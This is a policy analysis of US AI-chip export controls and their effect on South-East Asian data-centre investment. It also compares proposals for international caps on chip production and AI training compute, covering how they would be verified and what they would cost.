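This uncertainty did not stop investment in South-East Asia. Reuters attributes the rapid spread of data centres in places such as Singapore to the gap left by the abandoned worldwide rule. Banks and funds have lent more than $49 billion to Asian data centres since 2023. Developers evidently thought they could earn enough before the gap closed, and some prepared for that. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes contracts that let the operator cut off a Chinese customer if American export rules changed.

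### H200 licences and Chinese permission

Nvidia's H200 chip shows that a company may need to predict what two governments will do. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) replaced the usual refusal of such licences with case-by-case review. Sellers must show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity away from American buyers, and Chinese buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The rule also limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American users.

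That last condition becomes more restrictive over time, even if the rule doesn't change. If Americans buy 1 million of a chip, China can buy up to 500,000. Once American buyers move on to newer models, their total stops growing and so does China's allowance, although Chinese buyers may still want the old chip.

The nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in the licensing data are those Chinese companies had permission to receive. Deliveries lagged far behind, at least early on. In January, Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that the H200 was not allowed in. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors in late February that the company had earned nothing from the licences so far and did not know whether China would admit the chips. Beijing reportedly let a few large internet companies import some of them, while pressing the same companies to buy Chinese ones. The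 estimate that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips to China in the first half of 2026 covers all its models, not only licensed H200s. By mid-November, Nvidia was telling investors that it no longer shipped licensed products to China, according to Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026).

A factory that had reserved capacity for 900,000 chips because of the licences would have made a serious mistake. BIS also handled applications for the same chip differently in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned every application without a decision.

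### A rule that reached existing contracts

Export rules normally apply to future shipments. The November 2026 rule also applies to chips that operators have already installed and leases they have already signed. A data centre abroad that rents more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese companies has until mid-February to obtain a licence or drop those customers.

Operators had reasons to think that renting out computing power was legal. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover it, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After officials abandoned the worldwide rule, *Throwing Away The Toaster*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, concluded that no American export control would restrict such rentals. When BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it would enforce licensing for Chinese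 companies' foreign subsidiaries, it did not ask data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

In November BIS said that one of its 2023 rules had always covered data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. National Law Review calls this reading retroactive. BIS is asking companies that broke the rule, as it now reads it, to report themselves. Lenders therefore have to worry about past leases as well as future ones.

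The direction of policy was public, however. BIS had said in 2023 that it was concerned about rented computing power, and the rule it abandoned in 2025 would have restricted some of it. Investors could not know when restrictions would take effect, what threshold would apply or how the rules would treat leases they had already signed.

Companies still don't know how officials will apply the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS did not define how much computing power is "significant" enough to require an existing operator to apply for a licence, though the agency seems to mean the published threshold. BIS listed no criteria for granting a licence. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. WilmerHale also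 doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule, because the agency earlier backed a bill that would grant that power, and Congress has not passed the bill. A court might strike down part of the rule.

Enforcement is just as hard to predict. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department had resisted it "to the bitter end", according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Commerce must now enforce it. Within a week of the announcement, Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for looser controls. ChinaTalk attributes his return to pressure from Trump.

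Sellers have gone further than the rule requires. Nvidia reportedly told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* (Leon) reports that chip sellers now refuse any cloud company that rents any capacity to Chinese clients, though the rule would allow about 220 of Nvidia's B300 chips and Nvidia's own earlier policy allowed up to half of a customer's capacity. The New York Fed study found that American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not blacklisted. Vague rules probably make this worse, because sellers that can't tell exactly what is banned have to refuse some sales that may be legal.

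### What South-East Asian operators lost

The rule has been in force for just over two weeks. The evidence of its effects so far consists of announcements, rental prices and bankers' comments to reporters. Official investment figures will take months to appear.

Lenders reacted first. The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* describes three loans that were in doubt by late November.

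| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | Lenders' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some delayed while they investigated |
| Aolani | $480 million | ByteDance | Several reassessed the loan |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Alibaba | One withdrew and others asked more questions |

Bloomberg reported that more than a dozen bankers said they were waiting for answers about how the rule would affect borrowers, which fits the value-of-waiting model. Bloomberg did not expect projects to stop altogether, but some deals had already fallen through. The Malaysian arm of the Dubai developer Damac gave up its deposit and cancelled a $49 million land purchase four days after announcing it.

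SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, though some of the delayed deals may go ahead in the spring. Earlier in November, Oracle had cancelled a five-year lease to Tencent, worth about $7 billion, because of informal pressure from two governments, though no rule yet prohibited the deal. American officials had raised concerns with Oracle, while officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had urged Tencent to support Chinese chip makers, according to 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма*, a Bulgarian account of a Financial Times report.

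Rental prices give a rough idea of how much an operator loses because the rule is strict, and how much because it came suddenly. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 about three and a half weeks later. Suppose an operator has 1,000 B300s, rents them out 80 per cent of the time and can replace its Chinese customers only at the lower price.

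| Situation | Revenue in the first year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese customers stay | $54.1 million | None |
| New customers arrive the same day | $50.4 million | $3.7 million |
| New customers arrive after three months | $37.8 million | $16.3 million |

Losing the Chinese customers costs $3.7 million a year, and three idle months cost another $12.6 million. With a year's notice, the operator could have found new customers before the old ones left and avoided most of the $12.6 million loss. For an operator like this one, the lack of warning matters more than the ban, at least for the first few years. If loan repayments are due during the idle months, the operator might not survive that long.

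### Where the freed chips may go

American AI companies are short of chips and could use what Chinese companies give up. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk estimates that the rented clusters large enough to train advanced models are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. That is around 6 per cent of the world's AI compute in May 2026, which American developers could absorb without much difficulty, though it would be a large loss for Malaysia.

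Some operators are already turning to American customers. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that began the year with some $2.5 billion of hardware, signed the San Francisco company FriendliAI in September and wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its clients by mid-2027. Ronit Jain, whose start-up Liquid Compute tracks rental prices, says operators across Asia are trying to sell spare capacity to the United States. Buyers seem to be taking most of it, since a glut should have lowered prices by more than the 7 per cent they fell. A B300 still costs 58 per cent more to rent than it did a year earlier. Jain says prices were already falling in October, so the rule can't have caused all of the drop.

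Some operators will not find American customers. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some small companies with only Chinese clients may find it more profitable to disappear and smuggle their chips into China. Even if total investment in the region recovers, more of it may come from American companies and less from local ones, because American-owned companies are largely exempt from the new country licences and local rivals have to apply for them. That could favour CoreWeave, which plans 360 megawatts of capacity in Indonesia by 2028.

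The rule most clearly hurts Chinese companies, and its strictness matters more to them than its suddenness. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.2 billion, on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027. It may now move as much as half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Alibaba and ByteDance plan similar shifts. All three are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule before deciding how much to move.

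Not all of the spending will move, because Chinese factories can't make enough chips. Tencent's total spending in 2027 may fall below this year's, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. So the rule appears to reduce investment in China and change who uses the chips in South-East Asia. Its effect on total world investment will depend on how many of the region's planned data centres find other customers.

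### What makes a rule predictable

Officials can make rules predictable by giving notice, protecting existing investments, stating the thresholds and announcing review dates. Each of these measures helps investors, but in an export control it also helps the buyer the control is meant to stop.

Announcing controls in advance lets buyers stockpile, as Chinese companies did before the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory. BIS partly avoided this in November by restricting new shipments almost at once and giving existing data centres 90 days to comply. This approach would work better if operators knew what they had to show to get a licence. Stockpiling would be less of a problem for a production quota, which aims to limit everyone's supply rather than keep goods from one buyer, though companies might still rush to order before it began.

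Protecting existing investments has a similar drawback. Letting current leases run to their end would have spared Malaysian operators the sudden loss, but it would also have left Chinese developers with their rented chips for up to several years. However, an investor who has seen one rule break existing contracts will expect another to do the same, which lowers the value of any long-lived project. The same concern applies to US allies if they think Washington might change the terms on which they use US chips.

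A fixed threshold becomes stricter as chips improve, as the 40-bit limit on encryption did. The November limit equals 758 H100s but only 223 B300s. Officials could publish a schedule for raising the limit each year, or tie it to the best chip on sale, so that companies would know years ahead what they could buy. The limit has also changed between rules. The abandoned worldwide rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit, though that rule counted purchases and the new one counts access for Chinese companies.

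A review date can itself delay investment, because companies know when a rule might change. A company deciding on a subsidiary in September 2026 knew that the suspension of the subsidiaries rule would end on 9 November and had good reason to wait until then. Reviews deter less investment if officials say beforehand what evidence they will use and promise that any change will apply only to new projects.

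The remote-access rule is formally interim, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 18 January. Existing operators need licences by 17 February, so officials will have a month after comments close to correct the rule before it cuts off the operators' customers.

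## Proposals to cap AI chips and compute

American rules limit only who may use the chips, so a Malaysian data centre that loses its Chinese customers can look for American ones. A worldwide cap would apply whoever the customers were, so finding new ones would not help. Several groups that fear advanced AI have drafted plans for such a cap, and the effect on investors would vary greatly from plan to plan. A chip quota that grew every year would mostly raise prices and slow the building of factories. A ban on large training runs would remove the main reason for buying the biggest clusters. A moratorium on new AI chips would shut down the industry that makes them.

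*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight plans and studies of how to enforce an international AI agreement. Six would track newly made chips, but only two would cap the number produced.

### Quotas for chip makers

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting AI chip production through quotas. One co-author is from PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development. Governments would first agree which chips the quotas cover, using measures such as memory speed and benchmark scores. Countries would divide the quotas among their own manufacturers, coordinating through a treaty or an alliance of chip producers. A company would need a licence to make more than a set number of these chips. If it cheated, it could face fines or lose its licence or its access to lithography machines and design software.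 Makers would log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof record, and inspectors would compare the record with factory output and shipments.

The plan has no formula for dividing the total, which would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Governments would be bargaining over money as well as safety, because most of the scarcity rent goes to whoever holds the rights. Taiwan would want quotas based on where chips are made, while the United States would want them based on where chips are designed.

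Al Ramiah and colleagues take two existing systems as models. The US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs from its forecast of legitimate need, and the oil exporters' group OPEC holds back output to support the price. A chip regulator that copied the drug quotas would try to supply every approved user. Investors in useful AI would then lose little if the forecast was right, whereas a regulator that copied OPEC would keep all buyers short of chips.

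The effect of a quota also depends on whether it limits the number of chips or their total computing power. A limit on the number of chips would encourage designers to pack more computing power into each one, much as Texas oil owners drilled extra wells when each well had its own allowance. A limit on total computing power would avoid that but leave factory capacity idle. If each wafer yielded 30 per cent more computing power every year, meeting a fixed limit would take 23 per cent fewer wafers after one year and 41 per cent fewer after two. Foundries and memory makers would then have little reason to expand.

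Al Ramiah and colleagues want governments to adjust quotas as risks, demand, stockpiles and politics change. That is sensible for safety, but a chip factory takes years to build and pay for, and investors who could not predict the quota three years ahead would have good reason to delay investing.

### A moratorium on new chips

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips. They reason that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet, and that a few dozen advanced factories would have to make it.

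A complete stop to production is easier to check than a quota. Barnett and colleagues judge that governments already have the technology to confirm from satellite images and electricity readings that a factory has closed, while inspecting a working factory would take significant further effort. They add that one state might impose the moratorium alone as a last resort.

Investors would not build AI chip factories during a moratorium of unknown length. Existing plants could make other chips but would probably earn less from them, and some skilled staff would leave. Chip makers would lose their AI business at once. Companies that already owned AI chips, including the frontier developers the moratorium is meant to slow, would gain because the price of renting chips would rise. Training a leading model takes only a small part of the world's existing chips, so developers could keep training larger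 models until their chips wore out, unless governments limited training too.

Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a milder proposal, from a working paper that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train new models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. Foundries, memory makers and cloud companies would keep much of their business, so this plan would deter far less investment in hardware. But William Fithian, who co-wrote the working paper, accepts that the new chips would take time to produce, and governments would have to monitor the existing ones in the meantime.

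### Limits on training

Other plans would limit what developers may do with chips. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto its decisions.

| Compute used in training | Rule |
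|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared data centre that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. According to the draft, such a cluster would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

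On the same assumptions, 100,000 H100s would reach the upper threshold in less than three hours. According to Fithian, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for roughly four to six months, which implies about 1,000 times that threshold or more. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, was already at three times the threshold. The draft would therefore end almost all commercial investment in frontier training.

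The ban would help smaller developers in one respect, by preventing large companies from outspending them on training. At the late November rental price for Nvidia's B300, the largest permitted run would cost about $600,000, which many start-ups could afford.

A ban would reduce chip makers' sales only if training orders exceeded the shortage of chips. Suppose buyers want 130 chips, factories can make 100, and 40 per cent of the orders are for training. A ban would remove 52 orders and leave 78, so chip makers would sell 22 fewer chips. If training made up only 20 per cent of orders, they would still sell all 100.

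The draft also lets the two governments cap yearly chip production at a level that would replace old chips and allow modest growth. A ban on new chips was considered but rejected because chips would still be valuable for permitted uses. The cap is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips while large training runs are illegal, then leaving the agreement and starting one immediately.

Earlier proposals differ on where to set the cap. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, also chose 10^24 FLOP and expected yearly reviews to lower it. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an initial cap of 10^27, a thousand times higher. Even that would now affect the largest developers if the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra is right. Aguirre would also limit the speed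 of a finished system to 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

The AI companies' own proposals are milder and would not restrict chip supply. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, though he did not suggest a number. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A wait of that length would cost a developer some revenue but would hardly affect whether a data centre is worth building.

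### Cheap steps that keep a cap possible

In August 2026 Barnett argued for measures that governments could take before deciding whether to restrain AI. *The Closing Window* warns that the option of restraint could disappear if chips spread too widely to track, if better methods make small clusters sufficient, or if someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Deleting such a model would not help much, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that no copies remain.

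Barnett wants governments to track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and steer small buyers towards renting instead of owning. He also wants them to fund research on monitoring chips and make developers report what their models can do, and he wants Washington and Beijing to share information. He expects these steps to cost relatively little, which seems right for large companies. They would be harder on small cloud companies that buy chips to rent out, because they favour a few large data centres and the companies that own them.

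Investors might read the preparations as a sign that a cap is coming, but governments that had not prepared might have to act more harshly. Barnett notes that states unable to trust their monitoring might switch off all AI chips, ending even safe uses. The severity of a rule may matter more to investors than its likelihood. In the earlier calculation for long-lived projects, a rule that closed the market lowered a project's value more than a milder rule that was twice as likely.

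### The case for caps

Supporters argue that advanced AI could be catastrophically dangerous. The draft agreement cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. The survey measures expert worry, and nobody has a reliable way to turn that into a probability. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, yet he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely if they slow down somewhat, while MIRI's researchers think the safety problem may take decades to solve.

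Supporters also claim that compute is the easiest input to control. Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive and hard to make, and adds that designers can build security features into chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer AI's chokepoint. The supporters' claim holds up best for training the largest models. Barnett points out that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Some specialised biology models need little compute at any stage.

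The last step in the argument is that slower supply gives more time. Rough arithmetic shows how much. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's yearly output will grow from the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 to about 48 million in 2027 and nearly 100 million in 2028. If the world has about 35 million at the end of 2026 and none wear out, it will have about 183 million by the end of 2028. The table shows how much later the world would reach that level under a cap that began in January 2027. The last column assumes that better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year.

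| Cap on yearly output | Output in 2028 | Delay if methods stay the same | Delay if methods keep improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by half each year | 52 million | 10 months | 3 months |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 23 million | Almost 4½ years | 7 months |
| No new chips | 0 | As long as it lasts | 18 months |

Barnett and colleagues wrote that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades even without limits on research or existing chips. The last column makes a delay of decades hard to believe, though it probably understates the delay, because researchers with fewer chips would find new methods more slowly. Barnett's study of past algorithms suggested that even severe caps would have blocked only about half of them. The draft agreement also restricts research on AI algorithms, a step it calls "normally a bad idea", because a limit on compute alone would become less effective as methods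 improved.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to gain enough time to solve the safety problems, but concedes that nobody can guarantee quick progress on them. A moratorium would help only if researchers and governments used the extra time to work on those problems.

### Which losses count against a cap

People who propose these caps want less investment in frontier models, so showing that a cap would deter it does not refute them. A critic has to show that the cap would harm something they also value, such as useful AI, safety research or the position of countries that keep to the agreement.

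#### Useful AI

The draft acknowledges that its agreement would give up some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The agreement would keep existing models running and make exceptions for narrow uses. A training limit can allow for these exceptions fairly easily, but a chip quota cannot, because the chips go to the highest bidders regardless of use.

Suppose frontier developers want 60 chips and will pay up to $50,000 each, while hospitals and universities want 40 and will pay up to $35,000. If a quota limited sales to 70 chips, the developers would outbid the others and still buy all 60, while hospitals and universities would get 10 instead of 40. Governments could reserve chips for approved uses, but officials would then have to judge thousands of applications, and companies would have a reason to disguise frontier work as medical work.

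#### Safety research

Safety researchers need compute too, and some problems appear only in the most capable models. If a cap stopped developers from building those models, researchers would have to study older ones. MIRI's researchers would accept this, since they think safety work is too far behind to catch up during a race. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations. It does not settle whether to allow research that makes a model both safer and more capable, so inspectors would have to decide.

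#### Established companies

A quota based on past production would protect existing chip makers from newcomers. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers discuss risks and potential regulations* summarised a 2024 warning from compute-governance researchers that powerful companies might use state control over compute for their own ends. An auction would let newcomers bid, though rich companies could still outbid them. A low training limit would help small developers more, as the $600,000 example shows, but they would need staff to deal with inspectors. Being restricted to approved methods would also remove one of a start-up's main advantages.

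#### Rival countries

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan as examples of governments that could set quotas, but not China. Leaving China out would matter little at first. Feith (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Huawei would probably make only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

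In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 34 to 44 per cent of Huawei and Nvidia's combined output if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2026 level, but only 9 to 13 per cent if Nvidia's cap grew by half each year. A strict cap that excluded China would therefore help Chinese chip makers in the same way that Japan's restraint on memory chips helped Samsung.

Supporters answer that China should be part of the agreement, and that members could withhold chips and chipmaking machines from countries that stay out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" along these lines, under which members would not use the best chips for excessively risky training and non-members could not buy them. This would give most countries a strong reason to join, but China's reason would be weaker unless joining let it buy more chips,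 because American rules already block much of its supply.

MIRI's researchers do not recommend that the United States stop alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He concludes that a lead gained by dropping safety rules would not last. The same figures also suggest that a country could quickly lose its lead by slowing down alone.

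Abiri also argues that clear rules attract investment by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental rules, which usually change how companies make a product without limiting how much they sell, so it is better evidence for stable safety standards than for a quota.

#### Evasion

Inspectors could visit factories, follow chips from maker to buyer and check what data centres run on them. Large violations would be hard to hide because a leading training run occupies a huge site for months, and expensive chips leave sales and tax records. Small violations would be much easier to hide. According to the draft, governments could readily find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, it is uncertain whether they could find clusters of 1,000, and finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. Developers could also hide a large run by spreading it across many small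 sites, if that method ever works for the largest models. Even perfect inspection would only reveal that a country had broken the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that shared export controls are hard to protect against a member that later decides to leave.

#### Chip factories

A cap would probably do its most lasting economic damage by delaying new chip factories. If governments lifted it after five years, chip makers would need several more years to build the plants they had put off, so chips for useful AI would still be scarce after the danger had passed. Some of the investment might go into factories for other chips instead.

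Some supporters see slow recovery as an advantage. The draft estimates that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure. It still favors keeping the chips and monitoring them. Anyone less sure of the danger has a stronger reason to keep the factories, because governments can lift an unnecessary training ban more easily than they can rebuild an industry.

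### Design choices

The same reduction in computing power can cost investors more or less, depending on how governments design the cap.

| Choice | Effect on investment | Effect on the cap's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling | Little reason to build new factories | Buys more time, but outsiders gain share quickly |
| Growing ceiling | Factories expand more slowly | Buys less time |
| Free rights | Existing chip makers keep the extra profit | Easier for the industry to accept |
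| Auctioned rights | Chip makers keep less, but newcomers can enter | Raises money that governments could spend on safety research |
| National cap | Production or training moves abroad | Weak unless other countries follow |
| Joint cap | Fewer places to move to, so more projects end | Stronger, but hard to negotiate |
| Limit on supply | Every AI user pays more | Harder to break suddenly, because no stockpile builds up |
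| Limit on training | Frontier developers bear most of the cost | Leaves chips that a country could turn to large training runs |

Under any design, a published schedule would let a foundry plan a factory, but supporters want to be able to tighten a cap when a new danger appears. The draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the training thresholds immediately for thirty days if delay posed a security risk. Extending the change would require approval from Washington and Beijing. Governments could keep this power over training, since a developer can stop a run within hours, and promise factories several years' notice of any change in their quotas.

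Combining two mild limits may also work better than one severe limit. A ban on the largest training runs would restrict frontier developers directly without restricting hospitals. A production ceiling that rose with demand from permitted uses would prevent stockpiles of chips without causing shortages for other users. Chip makers would lose the growth they expected from frontier training but could still invest to serve other customers. The draft agreement proposes a similar combination, but its training limit is so low that the effect on frontier developers would be severe.
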